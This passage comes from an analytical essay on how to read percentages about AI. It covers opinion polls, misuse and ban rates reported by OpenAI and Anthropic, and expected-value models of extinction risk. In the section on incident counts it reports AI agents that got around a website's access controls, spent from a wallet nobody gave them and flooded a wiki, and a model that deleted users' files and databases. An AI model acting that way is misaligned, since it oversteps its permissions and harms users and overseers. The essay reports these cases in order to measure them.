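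People may see AI as more harmful to society than to themselves partly because they think bad things happen to others. Quinnipiac's questions on work fit this explanation. 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. However, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 found a gap even when neither question was about the respondent. In that survey, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for "the average American." Some people may be thinking of harms to elections or public trust, which do great damage without any one person feeling much of it.

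The two sets of answers are consistent. If AI saves most people an hour a week but ruins a minority, most people can be right to expect that they will gain and society will lose.

Poll answers can also depend on whether people consider how severe an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose someone gives AI a 90% chance of making life somewhat better and a 10% chance of wrecking civilisation. Quinnipiac's question is about what AI will do, so this person would probably answer "more good". The Lowy Institute asked people to weigh up "potential benefits and risks", and the same person could reasonably answer that the risks outweigh the benefits, because the harm of a wrecked civilisation would far exceed the benefit of a somewhat better life. The gap between Australia's 64% and America's 55% therefore doesn't show that Australians are more pessimistic.

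A Research!America poll asked which of two statements came closer to people's view: that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives, or that it presents "significant risks" to their quality of life. In 2026, 42.6% chose the first and 48.7% the second. The question doesn't require people to weigh benefits against harms. Both statements can be true, and someone who fully believes both still has to pick one or answer "not sure".

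A poll can ask about likelihood and severity separately. An older American survey asked how likely various global risks were to happen within ten years, and then how large the negative impact would be if they did. Its questionnaire is in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

An overall answer also depends on which uses of AI come to mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans about AI's impact in 13 areas over the next ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy and data security the figures were 6% and 69%. Medical research was the only area with more optimists than pessimists. Someone who has just read about a new drug may therefore give a different overall answer from someone whose bank details have just leaked.

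### Direction and change

The polls do show that more Americans view AI's effect on society negatively than positively. This was true in every poll in the table, with or without a middle answer. Annenberg's question about the effect on the United States also drew more negative answers (39%) than positive ones (18%) in June and July 2026.

These opinions are also fairly settled. Most of Annenberg's respondents had answered the same question in February and March, and their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets ranked the respondents in the same order, while random answers would give a correlation near 0.

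In LEAP, 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect, more than double Annenberg's 18%, although both questions were about the United States. LEAP asked about 20 years and Annenberg about ten, and some of LEAP's public panelists had been answering detailed questions about AI since 2025, which may have changed their views. LEAP also found a gap between experts and the public, as the Pew Research Center did in 2024, when 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected a positive impact on the country.

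Respondent shares are most useful for tracking change, if the wording stays the same. The Lowy Institute asked its question in 2024 and again in 2026, and the share who said the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% to 64%. The margin of error in 2026 was about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The share who gave the opposite answer fell by almost as much, from 45% to 34%, so the rise did not come from undecided people making up their minds.

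The shift doesn't show how much anyone's estimate changed. The extra 12% might have moved from just below an even split of harm and good to just above it, or from strong optimism to strong fear. They may also have changed their answers without learning anything about AI. Australians were gloomier in general in 2026, and pessimism about the country's economy rose by 12 points in a single year.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell seven, from 18% to 11%. Among people who chose a side, the share expecting more harm rose eight points, from 54% to 62%.

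A change in a question's wording can make poll results from different years hard to compare. Pew asked about AI's impact on the United States in 2024 and about its impact on society in 2026. The share of negative answers was 35% in 2024 and 40% in 2026, but some of that five-point difference may come from the new wording.

### From shares to risks

News reports often describe these shares in terms of risk. Bloomberg's headline *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) refers to Quinnipiac's 55%, but Quinnipiac didn't ask whether AI was likely to harm people. Someone who expects a lot of good and a little harm from AI would say both that it is likely to harm them and that it will do more good than harm. Bloomberg also called the change since 2025 "an 11% increase", but a rise from 44% to 55% is 11 percentage points, or 25%.

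HotHardware's headline, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, presented the same forecast about daily life as a judgment of AI's effects today. Draeger (2026) based the headline *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* on a question about the American economy. In response, 45% said AI's effects would be negative, 17% positive and 24% equally both. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, interpreted Pew's survey as showing an overwhelmingly negative view of AI, although 60% of respondents did not choose a negative answer about society.

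The figure most likely to mislead is in the ABC poll, where 33% of Americans rated the risk that AI's growth will lead to human extinction as "high". A hurried reader could easily remember this as a 33% risk of extinction. The poll didn't define "high", and for extinction many people would call 5% high. If the 33% all had a 10% chance in mind and everyone else had 1%, the average would be

$$0.33\times10\%+0.67\times1\%\approx4\%$$

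Pollsters can ask people for a probability directly. ANU's *Most Australians believe life was better 50 years ago* (2026) reports that in March 2026, on average, employed Australians put their probability of losing their job at 26.8%, and 30.3% of them were concerned that machines or computer programs would replace their jobs. The percentages are close, but the first is an average probability of job loss for any reason, while the second is the share of workers who were concerned about automation.

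## The share of AI use that is misuse

Companies that run chatbots can count harmful requests without asking anyone for an opinion or a forecast. To turn the count into a misuse rate, they need a definition of misuse, a way to find it and a total to divide by. The best-known percentage of this kind measures how many people talk to a chatbot while in distress, rather than misuse.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts that at about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

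The 0.15% is a rate of sensitive use, not misuse. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die isn't misusing it, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to guide them towards help. The figure also doesn't measure whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone.

### Users, messages and weeks

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Comparing this with the 0.15% of users would be a mistake, because the figure for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users doesn't. Two other categories allow a cleaner comparison:

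| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is seven times the share of messages in the first row and five times in the second. One worrying message in a week is enough to count a user, while all of that user's ordinary messages go into the total number of messages. If the people in the first row write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. (The seven is rough, since a rounded 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.)

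The percentage also depends on the length of the period. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share of users who did so at some point in a year would still be 0.07%. If they were different people every week and the user base stayed the same, the share would be 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. OpenAI could therefore report 0.01%, 0.07% or possibly more than 3% for the same year of chats.

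### Scams and biological weapons

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a figure closer to a misuse rate. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than they use it for scams. If that means a ratio of at most three to one, scamming makes up at least a quarter of these two uses combined.

That quarter is a share of scam-related use, not of all ChatGPT use. Finding scamming's share of all use would also require the total number of uses. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to spot scams millions of times a month. If that number were three million, people would also be using it for scams at least a million times a month. But a single use could be a worried person pasting in a text message or a criminal generating a script that thousands of victims will hear.

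Anthropic has a much smaller rate with a clear denominator. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use stopped the company's filters from blocking or logging dangerous requests by contractors. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in the affected chats and flag harmful biological content.

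The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a system by trying to get dangerous answers. That left 62, or about one in two million chats. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The same chats therefore give a rate of nine in a million, one in two million or zero, depending on how much checking follows the flag. Even the zero doesn't rule out misuse that the model failed to flag.

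### From flags to a rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that really are what the detector is looking for, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Together they convert a rate of flags into a rate of real cases:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. The flag rate is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged people has the disease. OpenAI doesn't give the precision or recall behind its 0.15%, so readers can't correct that figure for such errors. It also warns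 that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Precision can be very low. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) looks for people who are hostile to chatbots, using a list of phrases and an automated filter for toxic content. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of users' turns and 6.82% of conversations. But only 8.1% of the turns flagged by the filter alone contained hostility aimed at the assistant, compared with 35% of those flagged by both. The filter also missed attempts to bully a chatbot into breaking its rules, since these needn't contain toxic words. False positives and missed cases can partly cancel out, but there is no guarantee that they will.

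An AI model that labels conversations can also report problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't allow it to answer "no issues". A rate based on such a question would be close to 100% regardless of what people were doing.

### Nineteen cases, out of how many?

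Companies also publish many counts with no denominator. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. These cases aren't misuse by people, because the agents did things nobody had authorised.

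Nineteen cases would be one in a thousand if OpenAI's agents had carried out 19,000 tasks in that time, and one in a billion if they had carried out 19 billion. The count of 19 may also be incomplete, because most of the cases date from May or June and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. By 26 September, it had also notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

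It is also unclear what counts as one case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that researchers found on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI calls this the "wiki incident", so it could be counted as one case or as thousands.

A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will have a higher count than one that does neither, whose count would be zero. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (published documents about its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

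Counts of banned accounts are larger but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. Misuse may have grown that much, but the number of users may also have risen, detection may have improved, or a few operators may have opened millions of accounts. The bans also cover people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, which breaks the rules but isn't necessarily harmful.

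Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the same half-year, about 11% of the 398,000 appeals. That percentage doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because a spammer with a thousand disposable accounts has little reason to appeal, and some people banned by mistake will have left without appealing.

The unit changes again in OpenAI's report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing a piece of content and closing the account behind it count as two actions. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions. Dividing the number of "suspensions" by the number of users would therefore give neither the share of users whom OpenAI suspended nor the share who misused ChatGPT.

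### Ten uses out of ten billion

Even a perfectly measured misuse rate can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose people use an AI system ten billion times, and 0.1% of those uses, or ten million, are misuse. Nearly all of the misuse is petty fraud and the like, costing $100 each time, but ten cases are major attacks that cost $1 billion each.

| Kind of use | Number | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
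| Ordinary use | 9.99 billion | $2 of benefit | About $20 billion of benefit |
| Minor misuse | Just under 10 million | $100 of harm | About $1 billion of harm |
| Major misuse | 10 | $1 billion of harm | $10 billion of harm |

The ten major attacks cause $10 billion of the $11 billion of harm, or about 91%. The expected harm share, which is harm divided by harm plus benefit, is

$$\frac{11}{11+19.98}\approx36\%$$

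Someone could truthfully describe this system as 99.9% good and 0.1% bad by counting uses, or as 64% good and 36% bad by comparing the dollar value of the good and the harm. The two descriptions differ because the average misuse does $1,100 of harm, while the average ordinary use does only $2 of good.

A study could easily measure the misuse rate here and miss most of the harm. A random sample of a million uses would contain about a thousand cases of misuse, enough to estimate the 0.1% rate well, but would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including any of the ten major attacks. People who plan a billion-dollar attack are also more likely than petty fraudsters to hide what they are doing, so a detector might miss all ten attacks and still produce a rate that rounds to 0.1%.

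The rate is just as insensitive to which misuse a company prevents:

| Change | Misuse rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | $11 billion |
| Safeguards stop half of the minor misuse | 0.05% | $10.5 billion |
| Safeguards stop five of the ten major attacks | 0.1% | $6 billion |
| Minor misuse halves, but there are two more major attacks | 0.05% | $12.5 billion |

A manager with a target for the misuse rate would prefer the second row to the third, even though the third prevents ten times as much harm. In the last row, the misuse rate halves but harm increases.

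The harm from real misuse also varies widely from case to case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how much harm the average case does, but they do show how much damage a single operator can do.

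Misuse can also become more severe without becoming more common. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. If the company had caught 100 attackers in each period, the count would not have changed, but 23 more attackers would have been rated medium risk or higher. The study included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the shift may not be typical of everyone Anthropic banned.

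### Harm that isn't misuse

Even if no one misused AI, it would still harm some people who use it as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Those users had not misused the model, so their sessions count as ordinary use.

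If one ordinary use in 100,000 in the example also caused an accident like this, with a $50,000 loss, there would be about 100,000 accidents and $5 billion more harm. The harm share would rise from 36% to about 44%, but the misuse rate would stay at 0.1%.

Other harm is slower and harder to see. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were substantially higher in personal matters such as relationships. The study measured potential for harm rather than actual harm. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a message to their partner and sends it unchanged may regret it or be glad they did.

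The rate depends on how severe a case must be to count. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the most common severe kind, in about one conversation in 1,300, and milder forms in one in 50 to one in 70. Counting mild cases as well as severe ones makes the problem look roughly 20 times as common.

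According to the newsletter theslowai, the conversations came from one week in December 2025, and the study's automated classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. How reassuring that is depends on which conversations people labelled, because on a random sample, a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with people on whether a conversation was a severe case more than 99.9% of the time.

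### When a falling rate means less harm

Despite these faults, a misuse rate has a big advantage over the other percentages people attach to AI. A company can count misuse today, and an outsider with access to the same chats could check the count. By contrast, nobody can count possible futures, an expected harm share requires assigning a value to every kind of harm, and a poll counts people's opinions.

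A rate can also show whether safeguards work, if the company measures it before and after a change. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in 2025, it estimated that responses which fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations became 65% less common in real use. On a test of deliberately hard cases, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 39% fewer undesired responses. These reductions come from different conversations and judges, and sometimes a different older model, so no single figure measures the overall improvement. But failures fell in all three comparisons, which is decent evidence that the update helped.

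Whether a fall in the misuse rate means a fall in harm depends on two other quantities. If *N* is the number of uses, *m* the misuse rate and *h* the average harm per misuse, then

$$\text{harm from misuse}=N\times m\times h$$

A lower rate reduces the harm only if *N* × *h* doesn't grow enough to offset it. If the rate halves while use triples, cases of misuse rise by 50%. If use stays level but the remaining misusers are the more capable ones, *h* can rise enough to offset the lower rate, as in the last row of the table on safeguards.

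The fall in the rate also has to be real, since a company can lower its published rate by narrowing its definition of misuse or by detecting less of it. To check, the company can run its old and new detectors on the same month of chats and have people read a random sample of the chats that neither flagged. This would work well for common kinds of misuse but hardly at all for a kind that occurs once in a billion uses.

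Misuse can also move elsewhere when a company blocks it. A fraudster banned by one company may switch to a rival's chatbot or to a model that runs on their own computer. The first company's misuse rate then falls while the number of victims stays the same. One of the attackers in Anthropic's case studies used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so that misuse came through a legitimate customer's account. Measuring whether harm is falling across society requires counting victims as well as requests, for example through reports of fraud and data breaches.

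## The rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding: what a decision needs

In July 2026 *The Economist*'s editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he would get into one of his rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him. He had once given the same range for robots wiping out humanity. Her question was about whether to go ahead with AI at all, the largest decision that such a percentage could inform.

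He said yes, with a qualification. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he answers, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," then says that people can only try to make the bad outcome less likely. Another transcript, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), has "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." A Chinese report, ITHome's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), includes the qualification, but the transcript that 赵 published omits it and has only a plain yes.

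The missing words change the answer, because Musk seems to have been describing someone already strapped into the rocket, who can no longer refuse to board. But earlier in the interview he also gave a reason to board. He said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. That reason isn't enough by itself, since survival is also the most likely outcome of a flight with a 30% chance of crashing.

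### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that going ahead can end in only two ways. Write *G* for the gain if all goes well and *L* for the loss if it doesn't, both relative to not proceeding, and *p* for the probability of the loss. Going ahead has a positive expected value if

$$(1-p)\,G-p\,L>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\frac{G}{G+L}$$

| Size of the loss | Proceed only if *p* is below |
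|---|---|
| *L* = *G* | 50% |
| *L* = 4*G* | 20% |
| *L* = 9*G* | 10% |
| *L* = 99*G* | 1% |

Asking whether the good outcome is more likely is the right test only in the top row. Someone who would willingly board at a 20% chance of exploding must think that dying is less than four times as bad as the trip is good. At 10%, they only have to think it is less than nine times as bad.

At the threshold, expected harm equals expected benefit, or *pL* = (1 − *p*)*G*, so the expected harm share is one half. Converting the probability of catastrophe into the expected harm share, or the reverse, requires *G* and *L*. If *L* = 9*G* and *p* = 10%, a person can truthfully call AI "10% bad" in terms of probability and "50% bad" in terms of expected effects, and has no reason to prefer going ahead to staying put.

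### A holiday, five minutes and an operation

People usually make the comparison with a plane. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, and BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) asks in a headline, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* Suppose a traveller has 40 years left to live and values a fortnight's holiday as much as an extra fortnight of life. Forty years contain about 1,040 fortnights, so the traveller should accept at most about a 0.1% risk of death for the holiday, and a 10% risk is about a hundred times too high.

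The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives an example with an even smaller gain. A taxi driver asks a family whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman of OpenAI faced over releasing GPT-5. By the same arithmetic as for the holiday, saving five minutes justifies a risk of about one in 4.2 million, so the driver's 1% is about 42,000 times too high.

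These comparisons correct the impression that 10% is a small number, but they are persuasive because the passengers stand to gain so little. A drug that kills one patient in ten would be unacceptable for hay fever but might be a good choice for a cancer that is otherwise fatal. Anyone who thinks AI could end most disease will say that the plane is the wrong comparison, and the argument then has to be about *G* and *L*.

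### Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how much risk greater wealth could justify. In the first of two models in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to *g* = 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Every year of running the AI also carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance that humanity is still there is $e^{-\delta T}$. Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so society only has to choose the *T* that maximises

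$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

Here *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, on a scale where being dead is zero. The best time to stop is when

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta},\qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The quantity *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. Since *v* is already higher than that, society should never switch the AI on.

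How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula,

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

with the logarithm of *c* in place of the fraction when *γ* = 1. In the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2 or 3, the additions shrink so fast that well-being can never exceed the constant *ū*, however rich people become. With a yearly risk of 1%, the results are:

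| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With *γ* = 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. With *γ* = 2, and today's consumption counted as 1, *v* is 7*c* − 1, so the same increase, from 6 to 10, requires consumption to grow by a factor of only 11/7, or about 1.6. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore reach very different decisions if they disagree about how much more money is worth to people who are already rich.

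Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and his second model avoids them by looking for the largest one-off risk worth taking. Let $U_0$ be the value of the future without AI and $U_{AI}$ its value if AI goes well. Extinction is worth zero, so *L* is all of $U_0$, and *G* is $U_{AI}-U_0$. The cut-off is the threshold from before:

$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}=\frac{G}{G+L}$$

Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth and a yearly death rate of 1%, which makes life expectancy 100 years. He discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. With *γ* = 2, his equations then value the ordinary future at 325 years of today's consumption for each person now alive. Growth of 10% raises that to 341.7. A "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, raises it only to 350, because of the ceiling on well-being. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200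 years on average, 10% growth gives 458. The cut-offs follow directly:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, unlimited riches justify hardly more risk than fast growth does, but a longer life justifies much more. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so their value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra money does. By these figures, whether a 10% risk is tolerable depends mostly on whether AI will extend lives.

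Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* extends the model to include pauses. A coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best choice, according to an August 2025 correction to the paper.

### When not boarding is also fatal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses mainly on the prospect of longer life. Instead of the plane or Russian roulette, it uses the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

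His simplest model counts only the people who already exist. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

$$(1-x)\times1{,}400>40,\quad\text{that is, if } x<97\%$$

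Here, *L* is 40 years and *G* is 1,360. The 97% threshold is sensitive to these assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. It also falls if later years count for less. With a constant yearly risk of death and Bostrom's "medium" discount rate of 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 about 33, so the threshold drops to about 44%. And if ordinary medicine could deliver the same long lives without superintelligence, no extra risk would be worth taking to get them. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting considerably longer.

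Most of the paper is about when to launch, since waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best delay in these models is usually a few years at most. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because little waiting is needed, and so does very slow progress, because waiting barely lowers the risk. Bostrom prefers to reach the required capability quickly and then pause briefly, once researchers can test the real system.

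Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics have used the 97% figure to argue against the model. Suppose a bargain would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, so the bargain passes the test, yet hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

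I think this objection succeeds against using average life expectancy as a complete guide to policy, but Bostrom doesn't propose that.

The paper's later models also account for diminishing returns to extra years of life and give priority to the worst off. The version on the forum LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, opens with a warning that a full answer would need to include other important factors.

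### Giving the worst case extra weight

Some people would refuse a gamble even after agreeing on *p*, *G* and *L* and finding that its expected value is positive. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this can be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome, which a person is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvement on it. It multiplies that improvement by a function *r* of the chance of getting it:

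$$\text{value of proceeding}=-L+r(1-p)\,(G+L)$$

If *r* leaves probabilities as they are, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r*(*q*) = *q*², which treats a 90% chance of the improvement as if it were 81%. Proceeding then beats a certain zero only if

$$p<1-\sqrt{\frac{L}{G+L}}$$

For *L* = 9*G*, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5.1%, and for *L* = 99*G* it falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Jones's 4.9% cut-off, for *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, would become about 2.5%. This caution is separate from *γ*, which affects how much well-being people get from wealth. Buchak's function then applies to the chance of getting that well-being.

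Defenders of ordinary expected utility object that if two options have the same result when a coin lands heads, only what happens on tails should affect the choice between them. Risk weighting can violate that principle. Buchak replies that people may reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst case is. The formula also assumes that not proceeding is safe. If not proceeding is a gamble too, as it is for Bostrom's heart patient, the cautious person has to apply the same weighting to it, and caution may no longer favour it.

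### Passengers who never bought a ticket

The person who boards a rocket takes the risk and gets the trip. With AI, a few companies decide, and eight billion people bear the risk without being asked, unlike the passengers of Häggström's reckless taxi driver, who are asked first.

The gains and losses also differ from person to person. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left would have a longer expected life at any risk of death below 20 ÷ 28, or 71%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. At a 40% risk, a grandmother could sensibly want to board and her grandson to stay behind, but they would both be on the same rocket. Jones likewise expects people to accept more risk for growth if they are poor, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

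Adding up everyone's gains and losses produces a single threshold for acceptable risk, but it doesn't mean anyone has consented to that risk. Buchak has argued that someone choosing for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. With AI, that would mean accepting much less risk than a willing volunteer would.

However, consent can't be an absolute requirement. Drivers and power stations impose small risks on strangers, and stopping AI would also impose losses on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have been cured. Societies usually limit such risks and compensate the victims, but no one would be left to compensate after human extinction. The lack of consent is a reason to demand a much lower risk than a volunteer would accept, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

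Another difference, implied by Musk's qualification, is that he doesn't believe anyone can keep the rocket on the ground. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that the threat to humanity's survival remains, but that no individual can halt the global race and the choice was between watching and taking part. If he is right, the relevant question is what he does on board rather than whether he would board.

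### How much a policy changes the risk

Suppose a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and costs *K*, including any benefits of AI that it delays or gives up. Each catastrophe avoided replaces a loss of *L* with a gain of *G*, so the policy is worth having if

$$(p_0-p_1)(G+L)>K$$

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters here. A policy that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% does five times as much good as one that cuts it from 20% to 19.9%, even though a 20% risk is far more frightening.

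The earlier threshold applies to the special case of a complete and permanent halt, which would reduce the risk to zero and forfeit all of *G*. Such a halt is worthwhile if $p_0$ is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). That is the right test for a world government that could enforce a halt. A company considering quitting on its own needs a different calculation, because its rivals would carry on. Its departure might lower the risk slightly, or raise it if the company was more careful than the others. Two people who both put the risk at 15% can therefore disagree about whether to work at an AI company and both be consistent.

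The mathematician Timothy Gowers considers how much mathematicians could change the risk of extinction when he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. To save that many, they would have to cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If they cut a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, the expected saving would be about 820,000 lives.

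A calculation in dollars gives a similar answer. Jones values a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each such person, without counting anyone else's life. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) compares spending to reduce that risk with what the United States effectively spent during the Covid-19 pandemic.

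The level of risk still matters in two ways. It limits the possible reduction, since nobody can take five percentage points off a 1% risk. It also determines how many points a proportional reduction removes. A treaty that halves the risk removes ten points if the risk is 20% and half a point if it is 1%.

Musk has suggested a policy that can be judged this way. He told *The Economist* that competing AI companies should get a week or two to test each other's most advanced models before release. On the most generous assumption about speed, the model would immediately end all the deaths Bostrom counts, so a two-week delay would mean about 2.4 million deaths, or 0.03% of humanity. If each death counts equally, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.8 points. This comparison requires an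 estimate of how much the testing reduces the risk, but not whether the risk is 5% or 20% to begin with.

Even if he can't stop AI, as he claims, he could still have a large effect on it. In the same interview he said that founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split off, had unintentionally sped up AI. A person who can speed up a technology without meaning to can probably also make it somewhat safer or more dangerous.

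### Whether future generations belong in the loss

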